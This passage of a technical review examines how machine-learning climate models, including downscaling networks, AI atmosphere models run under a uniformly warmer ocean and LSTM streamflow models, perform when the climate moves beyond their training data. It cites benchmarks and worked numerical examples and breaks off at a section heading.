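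For rainfall on the wettest day, some models trained only on the historical period predicted the wrong direction of change. A network from the Swedish weather service predicted a decrease of about 2.5 per cent in both southern Africa and New Zealand, where the true change was an increase of about 18 per cent. One generative model came much closer, predicting increases of 23 per cent in southern Africa and 13 per cent in New Zealand. Training on the future period raised the predicted changes but did not markedly reduce the errors at individual grid points. Rampal and colleagues point out that those errors are a poor measure of model performance here, because a few chance storms determine the local change in the wettest day over a 20-year period.

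Training on future data did not help every model. One configuration trained on the warm period still predicted only 1.43 K of warming for the hottest day in New Zealand and 1.63 K in the Alps.

The two kinds of training differed in the amount of data as well as the climate it covered, since one used 20 years and the other 40. If the added years had helped only by supplying more data, they should also have improved the scores on the past, but they mostly did not. Rampal and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to the warmer climate in those years. The shortfall may be larger or smaller in practice. A method fitted today can use observations that run well past 1980 and include some of the warming, so it has less far to extrapolate to mid-century. But real observations are noisier than a simulation, and Rampal and colleagues expect extrapolation to be harder with them.

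### Whether past rank predicts future rank

Among the 40 configurations a user could choose from, the best for temperature in the past was often not the best in the future when training used only historical data. Rampal and colleagues describe large shifts in rank between the two test periods, with some models moving from low to high and others from high to low, apparently at random. The shifts were especially clear in the scores for the hottest day and for the overall distribution of temperatures. They largely disappeared when the training data included the future period.

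For precipitation, models that scored well on the past also tended to score well on 2041 to 2060 under both kinds of training. This is a limited success for the past scores, because the ranking measures how well a model reproduces the climate of each period and leaves out the change between them. The organisers excluded the change because it was so noisy for the wettest day. According to the paper, even models that rank at the top in both periods can therefore underestimate the increase in heavy rain. The same is true of temperature. A diffusion model from the University of Bristol came first or second in every overall ranking, yet its history-only version gave too little warming of the hottest day.

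The root-mean-square error of daily values, the score machine-learning researchers use most, was a poor guide to how well models reproduced even the present climate. Two models with low daily errors for precipitation did badly on long-term statistics, and some with higher daily errors did well. Suppose, for example, that a thunderstorm will bring 40 mm of rain to one of four valleys, each equally likely. Predicting 10 mm everywhere gives squared errors that add up to 1,200 mm², while putting all 40 mm in a randomly chosen valley gives 2,400 mm² on average. But a model that makes the first prediction for every such storm never predicts more than 10 mm in any valley. Generative models have larger daily errors but preserve the heavy rain, which is one reason they did better on precipitation extremes. Their advantage was much smaller for maximum temperature, which is smoother and easier to infer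 from coarse fields.

### Why other tests seem to disagree

In other tests of the same kinds of method, neural networks have sometimes done better and sometimes worse. When Hernanz and colleagues held out the warmest days in Spain, neural networks did much worse than linear regression. The same group also ran a pseudo-reality experiment, described in *Evaluation of statistical downscaling methods for climate change projections over Spain* (Hernanz, García-Valero and colleagues). *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* (González-Abad and Gutiérrez, 2024) reports that neural networks did better on temperature in that experiment than linear regression, support vector machines and methods that search the past for similar weather.

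The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. In the first, the methods had a single input, the air temperature aloft, and no training days as warm as the test days. Fog, rather than heat, may also have caused some of the errors, which were largest in valleys where fog is common, especially in winter. Fog can weaken the link between the temperature at the ground and that of the air above, so a network trained mostly on cool days may have learned a relationship that doesn't apply in summer. A flexible method benefits more from its flexibility, and is less likely to go wrong, when it has more inputs and the future partly overlaps the past.

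González-Abad and Gutiérrez trained two common network designs on real observations for Spain, gridded at 5 km from more than 2,000 stations, and applied them to global projections with high emissions. Both designs did well on historical data, but their performance in projecting future periods varied. An experiment like this is closer to practice than a pseudo-reality test, but no one has the right answer for the future. Researchers can see that two downscaled projections differ but can't measure how accurate either one is. The issue had seldom come up in earlier work. Nearly half of the deep-learning downscaling studies listed in the paper presented no future projections.

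A simulated future can also test models that don't do downscaling. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested emulators that predict monthly maps of temperature and precipitation from greenhouse gases and aerosols. One was ClimaX, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to a particular task). They used only simulations of 1850 to 2014 to adapt ClimaX and to train two simpler networks. They then tested all three on 2015 to 2023 and on scenarios with very low and very high emissions up to 2100.

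ClimaX had the lowest errors, but its precipitation error grew by up to 8.44 per cent in the changed scenarios, more than that of the simpler networks. Temperature errors stayed fairly stable. The models were inaccurate to begin with, which can make an increase of 8 per cent look small next to the failures in Florida. Even on held-out historical data, their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1 on the study's scale, while the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. Suppose a wrong response to warming adds an independent error of 0.4. A model that starts at 1.0 goes to √(1.0² + 0.4²) = 1.08, an increase of 8 per cent, while one that starts at 0.25 goes to 0.47, an increase of 89 per cent. The percentage change therefore can't show that these models extrapolate well, and it is weak evidence that the simpler ones are more robust.

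### Training on simulated futures

In the benchmark, adding a simulated future to the training data removed most of the shortfall for the hottest day. The model can then interpolate instead of extrapolating, but only for futures between the climates in the training data. A model trained on 1961 to 1980 and 2080 to 2099 would have to extrapolate again in a scenario with more warming than the one it trained on.

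A more serious problem is that the result now depends on the simulator. If a regional model warms a valley by 4 K where the real valley will warm by 5 K, a network trained on that model's future will also give about 4 K, and it will pass the pseudo-reality test perfectly. *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections* (Benestad, 2026) points out that regional models differ even when the same global model drives them. Most regional models with a grid spacing of 10 km also represent thunderstorms with a formula. Finer models that simulate convection directly produce different summer rain, so the benchmark's reference values for the wettest day are also open to doubt.

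Training on a simulator also limits how detailed the projections can be. A method fitted to observations can match their resolution, while an emulator can be no finer than the grid of the regional model it was trained on. About 40 per cent of users want projections at 1 km or finer, according to a survey that González-Abad and Gutiérrez cite. A planner may therefore have to choose between a method trained on observations of the real place, which don't cover the warmer climate, and an emulator trained on a simulation that includes the warmer climate but only approximates the place.

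Domain adaptation tries to avoid this choice. It uses coarse fields from the future during training, which global models provide in abundance, but no detailed ones. Wang, Yadav and Ganguly (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift*, applied it to daily temperature in the United States. Their network minimises

total penalty = error on past detailed fields + α · alignment penalty

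where α sets the weight of the second term. To compute that term, a small classifier looks at the features the network has extracted from a coarse field and tries to tell whether the field comes from the past or the future. Training improves the classifier, but at the same time pushes the network towards features that make the classifier fail. The network then has to base its local detail on features that look alike in both periods.

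This would be self-defeating if it also erased the warming. The design prevents that by adding the network's output to a smoothly interpolated copy of the coarse field:

detailed field = interpolated coarse field + learned local correction

The interpolated field contains the global model's warming, and the network supplies only the local correction. But the method assumes that the same features require the same correction in both periods. That assumption can fail, as it did in the Colorado mountains, where the correction changed when the snow disappeared. If the features contain no information about snow, making them look alike in both periods can't reveal the change, and future coarse fields alone don't show what the new correction should be.

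Wang and colleagues trained on data from 1951 to 2005 and tested on three later periods in a high-emission scenario. They chose all their settings using only historical data, because future data would not be available in practice. The table shows root-mean-square errors in °C for one of their three pairs of global and regional models. The first statistical method matches the mean and spread of past temperatures, and the quantile method corrects each rank separately while preserving the change projected by the global model.

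| | 2006–2040 | 2071–2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation only | 5.65 | 6.18 |
| Correction of mean and spread | 2.43 | 2.51 |
| Quantile correction | 2.47 | 2.85 |
| Neural network | 2.13 | 2.24 |
| Neural network with domain adaptation | 2.04 | 2.09 |

Domain adaptation reduced squared error relative to the plain network by 9 per cent in the first period and 12 per cent in the last, and it also had lower error for the other two pairs. The gain was largest in high mountains, where the error late in the century fell from about 3.1 to 2.5 °C. This is encouraging because coarse fields provide the least information there.

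However, the gain doesn't show how much better the method captures the warming. Late in the century, the squared error fell by 0.62 K². Removing a uniform bias of 0.8 K would have that effect, but so would slightly improving the day-to-day pattern without changing the average. Hot extremes were too cool across much of the country with and without domain adaptation. The quantile correction did worst of the learned methods late in the century, possibly because it preserves the global model's warming, while the regional model, which is treated as the truth here, warms by a different amount.

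### What a pass or a failure means

Hernanz and colleagues call success in a pseudo-reality experiment a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for trusting a method. It is not sufficient because the real climate may change in ways that the simulation doesn't. It is less obviously necessary, since a method could fail in a simulation with unrealistic snow and still work in real mountains. But a method processes simulated and real records in the same way, so a user who accepts it after such a failure needs a specific reason to think the simulation is wrong on the point where the method failed. Such a reason is hard to find if the method fails in several different simulations, as the history-only models did in all three regions.

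The usual design also makes the test too easy. Averages of a regional simulation over large cells still reflect some of its fine detail, such as the effect of real mountains on the air above them, which a global model with smoothed mountains lacks. The two models can also have different weather on the same day, because a global model often controls a regional one only at its edges. Rampal and colleagues used averaged fields to study the downscaling step on its own, and they think errors in practical use would probably be at least as large as theirs.

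Wang's team used actual global model output as input, so their experiment includes this mismatch, which accounts for part of the error of more than 5 °C for plain interpolation. But including it makes a bad score harder to interpret, since the error may come from the downscaling method or from a disagreement between the two physics models. Lanzante and colleagues chose averaged fields for the same reason as Rampal's team, and they doubt that a more realistic design would have let them explain the Florida and Colorado failures so clearly. The two designs are therefore most useful together, since the simple one helps researchers find causes and the realistic one helps them estimate how large the errors will be.

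A method may also need to work with global models it wasn't trained on. Planners usually want projections from many global models, but the benchmark's training data for each region was based on only one. A network may have learned how large-scale weather shapes local weather, or it may have learned patterns specific to that one model. Smaller studies have found that networks that performed competitively when applied to the global model used in training can do substantially worse when applied to another. The benchmark's design includes a second global model for each region, but the published rankings cover only the first.

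### The case for simpler methods

Benestad, of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, objects to how researchers compare AI downscaling with older statistical methods. Many comparisons test both on present-day weather. AI methods should do better on these tests because they have far more adjustable parameters, but that doesn't show how well they would work in a future climate. Benestad adds that the older methods in these comparisons are often weak, so outperforming them proves little.

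The alternative that Benestad favours is to downscale the climate instead of the weather. Most AI methods predict each day's temperature or rain, and statistics follow from the predicted days. One can instead predict the statistics directly from large-scale patterns. For daily rain, two numbers may be enough: the share of days that are wet, f, and the average rainfall on a wet day, μ. If rainfall amounts on wet days follow an exponential distribution, the number of days per year with more than x millimetres is

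N(x) = 365 · f · exp(−x/μ)

With f = 0.3 and μ = 8 mm, more than 40 mm falls on 0.74 days per year. If μ rises by 10 per cent, this rises to 1.16 days. The approach calculates the number of heavy days from the shape of the curve, so it avoids the problem of the four valleys, where predicting the average removed the extremes. It also needs little data and computing. Benestad reports that a well-designed statistical method can downscale more than 1,000 simulations in a few hours on a laptop.

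The criticism of the tests is sound, and the reversals in temperature rank support it. The case for the alternative is less complete. Benestad argues that mathematics can make up for scarce data because it holds everywhere and at all times. That is true of the formula once f and μ are known, and letting them change is better than assuming they stay the same. But the link between large-scale patterns and these two numbers is still fitted to the past, so it depends on stationarity as much as a neural network does. If thunderstorms respond to warming in a way that past variations didn't show, the predicted μ will be wrong, and the example shows that the heavy days depend strongly on μ. The alternative's computing advantage also matters less than it did, since one of the faster networks in the field has downscaled over 15,000 simulated years in less than a day on a single graphics processor.

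Neither Benestad's paper nor the benchmark directly compares the two approaches under a changed climate. The benchmark's simplest models, boosted trees and a two-layer network, were among the weaker ones for precipitation, but like all the others they predict individual days rather than predicting the statistics directly. Rampal and colleagues have published their data and scoring code, so a method of the kind Benestad recommends could be tested the same way, at least on the average, the wettest day and the other long-term statistics that don't require a prediction for each date.

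## Warming the ocean under AI models of the atmosphere

An AI model trained on a reanalysis has learned the real climate instead of a simulated one, so researchers have no known future to score it against. But they can change its inputs and check whether the response makes physical sense. The standard test is to raise the sea surface temperature by 2 or 4 K everywhere without changing the model.

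Most AI models of the atmosphere don't simulate the ocean. They take the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice as inputs and calculate the atmosphere above, including the air temperature over land. Researchers can therefore warm the ocean by changing the inputs. They run the model once with the observed sea surface temperatures and once with 4 K added to them. The model's response to the warming is the difference between the long-term averages of the two runs.

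Physics-based modellers have used this experiment since the 1980s. In their models, the air over the sea warms by about as much as the water, and the land warms more. Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, report that the CMIP6 models' average global response to 4 K of ocean warming is 4.48 K. If the air over the sea warmed by exactly 4 K, the land, which covers 29 per cent of the Earth, warmed by about 5.7 K.

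### Why land should warm more

The ocean heats up slowly, but that can't explain the difference here, because the experiment keeps the sea 4 K warmer throughout. The usual explanation, which Byrne and O'Gorman among others developed, is that air over land is drier. Several kilometres up, winds even out temperature differences, especially in the tropics, so the air there warms about equally over land and sea. Rising air links that level to the surface, and the energy it carries up consists of heat and of water vapour, which releases more heat when it condenses. The sum of the two therefore has to increase by about the same amount over land and sea:

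ΔT_land + 2.5 · Δq_land = ΔT_sea + 2.5 · Δq_sea

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and q is the grams of vapour in a kilogram of air. The factor is 2.5 because condensing one gram of vapour warms a kilogram of air by about 2.5 K.

Suppose air over the sea holds 12 grams of water vapour per kilogram and air over land holds 9, and both amounts rise by 7 per cent when the sea warms by 1 K. The sea air gains 0.84 grams and the land air 0.63, so the land has to warm by 1 + 2.5 · 0.21 = 1.5 K. This simplified calculation works best at low latitudes, but it shows why physicists expect land to warm more than the sea and would be very surprised if it cooled.

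### Eight AI models, one experiment

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) adopted a format that physics-based modellers introduced in 1989. Six groups submitted eight models to its first phase. The rules limited the training data to ERA5 for 1979 to 2014, and sea surface temperature and sea ice were the only inputs allowed to change from year to year. Each model produced five runs from late 1978 to the end of 2024. For comparison, Henn and colleagues used two runs of the atmosphere of GFDL's physics-based model CM4. One was an ordinary run that ended in 2014, and the other had the ocean 4 K warmer.

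The AI models did well on the standard tests. Their root-mean-square biases were mostly smaller than CM4's, although this comparison favours them because they had trained on the reference data. Most also reproduced El Niño's effects on temperature and rainfall around the world slightly better than CM4 did. These effects are a response to a change in the ocean, but the training data contained many examples of them.

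The models differed far more when the ocean was 2 or 4 K warmer than observed:

- NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to CM4, with about the right warming over the sea and more over land. NeuralGCM-HRD is a version of Google's hybrid model with finer output. DLESyM, from the University of Washington and the chip maker NVIDIA, is a neural network without equations of motion.
- ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen, two related models that began as weather forecasters, warmed the land but without the extra warming.
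- ACE2.1-ERA5 from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA's cBottle-1.3 and the University of Maryland's MD-1.5 cooled the land. They also warmed the air over the sea by less than the water beneath it.

Errors were less apparent in rainfall. Like CM4, most of the models that predict rainfall simulated more rain in the tropical rain belts, including some that simulated cooling over land. A plausible change in one variable is therefore weak evidence that a model's change in another is right.

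The eight models provide fewer than eight independent results, because NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD share the same underlying simulation and ArchesWeatherGen adds corrections to forecasts from ArchesWeather. DLESyM's success shows that a model can respond plausibly without built-in equations of motion. It is hard to say how much such equations help, because the comparison includes only one hybrid design.

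### Signs in the historical record

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) lists the three land-cooling models' biases in air temperature over land for 1979–2014 and 2015–2024. Subtracting a model's earlier bias from its later one gives its simulated warming minus the observed warming, which shows how far each of the three fell short. The table gives the biases and the shortfall in kelvin, next to Henn and colleagues' results for the warmer ocean.

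| | Bias 1979–2014 | Bias 2015–2024 | Shortfall in warming | Land under a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | +0.07 | −0.08 | 0.15 | warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | −0.19 | −0.40 | 0.21 | warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather | +0.14 | −0.07 | 0.21 | no extra warming |
| ArchesWeatherGen | +0.16 | −0.18 | 0.34 | no extra warming |
| MD-1.5 | −0.47 | −1.15 | 0.68 | cools |
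| ACE2.1-ERA5 | +0.09 | −0.60 | 0.69 | cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | +0.09 | −0.65 | 0.74 | cools |

The bias for 1979 to 2014 would have been a poor guide to which models cool the land. ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle-1.3 had smaller biases in that period than every other model except NeuralGCM-HRD. The shortfall in warming, however, separates the three models that cool the land from the other four by a wide margin. Calculating it involves the same subtraction that misleads in cross-validation of bias-corrected simulations, but here the models receive the observed sea temperatures, which removes much of the internal variability.

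If the shortfall were unrelated to the response to a warmer ocean, there would still be a 1 in 35 chance that the three models that cooled the land would have the three largest shortfalls. This suggests a link, but the comparison combines two papers' results after the fact and covers only seven models, some of them related. DLESyM also had a small advantage because its training data included the first 18 months of the test period.

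ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 already warmed too slowly within the training period, but cBottle-1.3 followed the observed trend well there and fell behind only after 2014, so a test without the later years would have missed its error. A model with a small shortfall could still respond poorly. ArchesWeather's shortfall was as small as DLESyM's, but ArchesWeather missed the extra warming over land. Singh and colleagues found that ArchesWeatherGen's warming at each latitude was nearly the same for 2 K of ocean warming as for 4 K. Such a model can look nearly right over the warming observed so far, like the tanh curve that follows a straight line up to 0.5 K and then levels off.

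### The pull towards the training climate

Singh and colleagues suspect that their models regress to the mean. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts an average of the outcomes in similar situations in its training data. If the sea is warmer than in any of that data, the most similar situations are all cooler, so the prediction is too cool.

A tiny error of this kind in each step can matter a great deal over a long run. Let x be how far the land is above its average temperature in the training data, in a climate where it should be 4 K above. Suppose a model's daily step is

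x(tomorrow) = x + 0.10 · (4 − x) − 0.02 · x

The middle term moves the land towards its correct temperature, and the last is a spurious pull back to the training average. The two balance at x = 3.33 K, so the land stays 0.67 K too cold for the rest of the run. This pull is then only 0.07 K per day, which is hard to notice in a weather forecast. In the training climate x averages zero, so the pull causes no bias.

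AI weather models drift at about this rate when they start from a warmer climate. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of three years: 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 that was about 1.5 K warmer than 2023. The root-mean-square errors for 2049 were similar to those for 2023. But in the 2049 forecasts AIFS cooled by 0.04 K per day, after showing almost no average bias in 2023, and Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.07 K per day, up from 0.03 in 2023. When they started from the colder climate of 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 K in ten days.

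Such a drift barely changes the root-mean-square error, because the bias is small compared with the errors on individual days. A global average can also hide it. GraphCast showed no overall drift in 2049 only because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans.

Rackow and colleagues interpret the steady forecast error as a sign that the processes behind day-to-day weather change little in a warmer climate. This is encouraging for the use of these models in short forecasts. However, the 2049 data came from a model related to the physics-based one whose output helped train AIFS and GraphCast, so the test may have been easier for them.

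Forecasts of today's weather show the same pull toward an earlier climate. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined December-to-February temperatures over land. For 2020 to 2025, forecasts from Pangu-Weather and another weather model, FourCastNet, most resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. In FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts, the hottest tenth of temperatures were 0.91 K too cold on average, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. Repeating the weather from nine days earlier gave a more accurate average climate, although it is much worse at forecasting individual days.

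Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, the model from which ACE2.1-ERA5 derives, on 1996 to 2010. It too lagged by 15 to 20 years, with an average bias of −0.35 K. This is more surprising because ACE2's training data included years before and after that period. The test climate was within the range of the training data, though well above their average, which corresponds to about 1975. Giving ACE2 the carbon dioxide concentration as an input didn't remove the bias.

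### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP's organisers excluded carbon dioxide because its concentration has risen so steadily that a network can use it to identify the year. In 1997 the concentration was about 363 parts per million, and a network could learn to associate that value with the strong El Niño that began that year. It would then reproduce the past partly through memorisation, which doesn't help in years with concentrations outside its training data.

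Leaving carbon dioxide out also causes problems. A model without this input can't simulate the effect of changing carbon dioxide alone. It may also treat warming caused directly by carbon dioxide as an effect of the sea temperatures that rose at the same time. Henn and colleagues think the missing input probably explains why ACE2.1-ERA5 failed to reproduce the historical warming, which ACE2 had captured. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, report that ACE2's separate responses to sea temperature and carbon dioxide were "not entirely realistic", even though the model reproduced global temperature trends over 80 years.

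The difficulty is that the two rose together. Write the warming over land as

land warming = a · S + b · C

where S is the warming of the sea and C the rise in carbon dioxide on some scale. Suppose that over the historical period S was 0.6 K, C was 1 and the land warmed by 0.9 K. Then a = 1.5 with b = 0 fits perfectly, and so does a = 0.25 with b = 0.75. If the sea warms by 4 K while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first pair gives 6 K of warming over land and the second 1 K. With a slightly larger b, a would be negative and the land would cool.

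Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, studied this problem with AI models that emulate SHiELD, a physics-based model from GFDL. They could therefore find the right answer for each experiment by running SHiELD itself. An earlier emulator, ACE2-SHiELD, had learned from simulations of the historical period, with carbon dioxide as an input. Given the observed sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, it warmed by only about 0.3 K from 1980 to 2020, much less than SHiELD. With the sea 4 K warmer, the land cooled in ACE2-SHiELD but warmed in SHiELD.

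The team then created training data in which ocean temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. In nine SHiELD simulations of five years each, the sea warmed by 1 K per year, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. An emulator trained partly on these simulations reproduced SHiELD's response to 4 K of ocean warming with a root-mean-square error of 0.22 K. A version trained on the same number of years, but without the random jumps, did clearly worse, so the improvement did not come from more data. Requiring the emulator to conserve energy made no clear difference in this experiment.

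The version without the random jumps did reasonably well near the surface when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. Its faults became obvious only with the stronger warming of 4 K, so passing a mild test doesn't show that a model will pass a harsher one.

The same problem appeared in a reverse experiment, in which Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide while the ocean was still cool. In an older emulator, trained only on climates that had fully adjusted to their carbon dioxide level, the lower atmosphere reached the temperature of a fully adjusted climate within about 90 days. In SHiELD it warmed only gradually, along with the ocean. The emulator trained with the random jumps followed SHiELD closely.

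However, that emulator no longer had to extrapolate to an ocean 4 K warmer, because the ocean in its training simulations had warmed by up to 5 K. Its success shows which data the earlier emulators lacked, but is little evidence of how neural networks behave beyond their training data. A reanalysis can't provide similar training data, because the real ocean and atmosphere have never varied independently in this way. Beucler and colleagues point out that such tests show how closely an emulator matches its physics-based model, not how closely it matches the Earth.

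### Objections to the test

For models trained on a reanalysis, the test has no known right answer, because nobody has observed a uniformly warmer ocean and physics-based models differ in their responses. It is therefore impossible to say whether NeuralGCM-HRD or CM4 is closer to the truth. Cooling over land still looks like an error, because both theory and physics-based models point to extra warming there, and in ERA5 the land has been among the fastest-warming parts of the world since 1979. Clark and colleagues' experiment also shows that the same kind of failure occurs when the right answer is known.

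A more serious objection is that warming the whole ocean evenly while everything else stays the same is physically unrealistic, as Singh and colleagues put it. Real warming varies from place to place, melts sea ice and comes with more carbon dioxide. A model that fails the test may still work when its inputs change together in the usual proportions. For instance, the emulator that reacted too fast to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide had accurately simulated an unseen climate with three times today's level, and a gradual rise from one to four times today's level. Henn and colleagues also caution that the test may not indicate how useful a model is for the recent climate. But a projection for 2100 may involve unfamiliar combinations of inputs, for example if carbon dioxide stops rising while the ocean continues to warm.

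The failures may also be partly due to how the models fill in sea surface temperature over land, where it doesn't exist but many networks require a value in every cell. The ArchesWeather models, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 fill the land with constant values. These stayed the same when the sea warmed, so the jump in their inputs at every coast differed by up to 4 K from anything in training. DLESyM fills the land by interpolating between the seas on either side, so its land values also rose by 2 or 4 K. ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM need no filling.

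Henn and colleagues conclude that the filled values don't fully explain the results. ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled the land without any filled values, and the ArchesWeather models warmed it even though their filled values stayed constant. The filling does make DLESyM's success harder to interpret, because the network received warmer values over land as input. Repeating its run with the land values held fixed would show how much the warmer values helped.

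### Agreement that disappears with warming

Landsberg and colleagues compared five AI models from AIMIP with five physics-based models. Without added ocean warming, the AI models agreed with one another more closely than the physics-based models did. For monthly temperature over land from 1979 to 2014, the variance between models was 0.73 K² for the AI group and 2.18 K² for the physics-based group. The AI models had all learned from the same reanalysis, so their agreement reflects shared data and isn't evidence that they would respond alike to new conditions.

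With the ocean 2 K warmer, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled, to 1.42 K². The variance among ACE2.1-ERA5's own five runs also rose, from 2.15 to 3.93 K². These figures probably understate the disagreement about warming, because the method first subtracts each model's long-term average. Landsberg and colleagues also left cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 out of the five models compared, because those two models' natural fluctuations were far too weak.

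## Checking the response of streamflow models to warming

Nobody can measure how much water a river will carry in the 2080s, but anyone can give a streamflow model past weather with 4 °C added and see what happens to the flow. This is a response test. One changes a single input by a set amount, keeps the others the same, and checks whether the output moves in a direction and by an amount that physics allows. The warmed-ocean runs of AI atmosphere models work the same way. For a river the check is simpler, because over many years nearly all the water that falls on its basin either flows out or evaporates, partly through plants:

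streamflow = precipitation − evaporation

Warmer air can take up more water, so if precipitation stays the same, evaporation should rise and streamflow should fall. Basins with glaciers are an exception, since melting ice adds water as long as the ice lasts.

A skill score, by contrast, measures only accuracy. Hydrologists mostly use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which the plant-growth experiment used in a rescaled form:

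NSE = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the observed flow

Without the rescaling, a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0 instead of 0.5, while a perfect model still scores 1. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this score can miss by fitting two simple models to the same flow record. The model that conserved water scored 0.97, and the other scored 0.93 despite losing 15 per cent of its water, a loss that did not appear in its output. Both scores count as very good under a common guideline, which sets the threshold at 0.75.

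### High scores on unfamiliar rivers

LSTM networks have usually done better on such scores than process-based models, the traditional kind that tracks stored water. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, trained networks on 141 river basins around the Great Lakes and tested them on 71 others. They used the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, variability and bias and is also 1 for a perfect model. The median score on the test basins was above 0.71 for the networks and between 0.54 and 0.58 for three process-based models that used settings from a nearby basin. Even process-based models calibrated on the test basins' own records scored only modestly higher than the networks.

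The gap may be due more to the older process-based models than to process-based modelling itself. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, used AI agents to help refine a process-based model that has 35 parameters per basin and no neural network computing the daily flow. In held-out years, its median NSE was 0.863 in Britain, where two LSTMs scored 0.869 and 0.862. It scored slightly higher than both LSTMs in the United States and Australia, but ensembles of three LSTMs slightly outscored an ensemble of Xia's model in Britain and the United States.

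### Warmth as a stand-in for sunlight

A network can score well by treating temperature as a sign of sunlight. Evaporation needs energy, which comes mostly from sunlight, and sunny days tend to be warm. In the records of 531 basins across the United States, the median correlation between daily temperature and sunlight is 0.85.

Warm places tend to be sunny. Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of these basins that receive almost the same precipitation. A basin 4 °C warmer than the other in its pair received about 9 per cent more sunlight. Its evaporative demand, the amount that would evaporate if water never ran short, was about 20 per cent higher, and its streamflow was about 20 per cent lower. But greenhouse warming can raise the temperature without increasing sunlight. Wi and Steinschneider calculated that 4 °C of such warming would raise the demand by only 9 to 14 per cent, with a median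 of 11.5.

Suppose a basin receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year and half of it evaporates. Let evaporation rise in proportion to demand.

| | Evaporative demand | Evaporation | Streamflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basin today | – | 500 mm | 500 mm |
| Another basin today, 4 °C warmer and sunnier | +20% | 600 mm | 400 mm |
| The first basin after 4 °C of warming, with the same sunlight | +11.5% | 558 mm | 442 mm |

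A network that attributes the whole difference between the two basins to temperature will predict 400 mm for the warmed basin, which reduces the river's flow by 100 mm instead of 58 mm. This mistake barely increases the network's error on past data, because temperature and sunlight nearly always rose and fell together. The same problem occurred in the AI atmosphere models with sea temperature and carbon dioxide.

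### The wrong direction, then the wrong amount

Wi and Steinschneider first ran a warming test in 2022, on 15 basins in California, and looked only at the direction of the response. Their LSTM had an average NSE of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best of three process-based models. It also did well on a demanding data split, scoring 0.79 when they trained it on the 15 coldest years and tested it on the 10 warmest. But when they raised temperatures by 1 to 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged, the LSTM's predicted total flow increased in 6 of the 15 basins, while in all three process-based models it decreased in every basin.

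An increase is conceivable, because if less snow accumulates, more water runs off in winter, when little of it evaporates. Wi and Steinschneider considered this explanation unlikely, partly because in observations, warming in the United States has mostly been associated with a smaller share of precipitation reaching the rivers. A version of the network trained on many more basins also predicted increases in places with little or no snow.

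They tried two kinds of hybrid. Training the network to reproduce a process-based model's evaporation and soil moisture along with the flow didn't remove the increases, even though the network reproduced both quantities very closely. Giving the network evaporation from the process-based model SAC-SMA as an extra input removed all the increases. But using evaporation from the other two models, HYMOD and VIC, produced more increases than before, so the result depended on which process-based model supplied the evaporation.

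The network trained on 531 basins across the country did much better. It predicted increased flow in only 27 of them, and 17 of those had at least some permanent snow or ice. More varied training data seemed to have solved most of the problem, judging only by whether flow rose or fell.

The 2024 study tested the amount as well. It used two formulas for evaporative demand:

Hamon: demand = a · daylight hours · e(T) / (T + 273.2)

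Priestley–Taylor: demand = b · R · s(T) / (s(T) + γ)

Here T is the temperature in °C, e(T) is the vapour pressure of saturated air, and s(T) is the increase in that pressure per degree. R is net radiation, the energy the surface gains from sunlight minus what it loses as heat radiation. The other symbols are constants, with γ about 0.066 kPa per degree. Demand depends on temperature and day length in the Hamon formula, and on temperature and net radiation in the Priestley–Taylor formula. If the temperature rises from 10 to 14 °C and R stays the same, demand increases by 28 per cent in the Hamon formula and 10 per cent in the Priestley–Taylor formula.

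With past weather, the two formulas give similar demand, and models trained with either had nearly the same skill. Wi and Steinschneider then added 4 °C. The median decline in average flow across basins was 17 to 25 per cent in the process-based models with Hamon demand, but only 6 to 9 per cent with Priestley–Taylor demand. In the LSTM, it was about 20 per cent even with Priestley–Taylor demand. The LSTM's decline evidently came from the temperature input and depended little on the demand input.

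The national network predicted an even larger loss of streamflow, about 25 per cent, in the 29 of its basins that lie in the Great Lakes region. It takes temperature, sunlight and humidity directly as inputs instead of using either formula, and its training data included far warmer basins. More varied data had mostly corrected the direction of the response but not its size. This makes sense if the error comes from comparing warm basins with cool ones, since adding basins with the same link between warmth and sunlight only reinforces the error.

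### The case for a continental network

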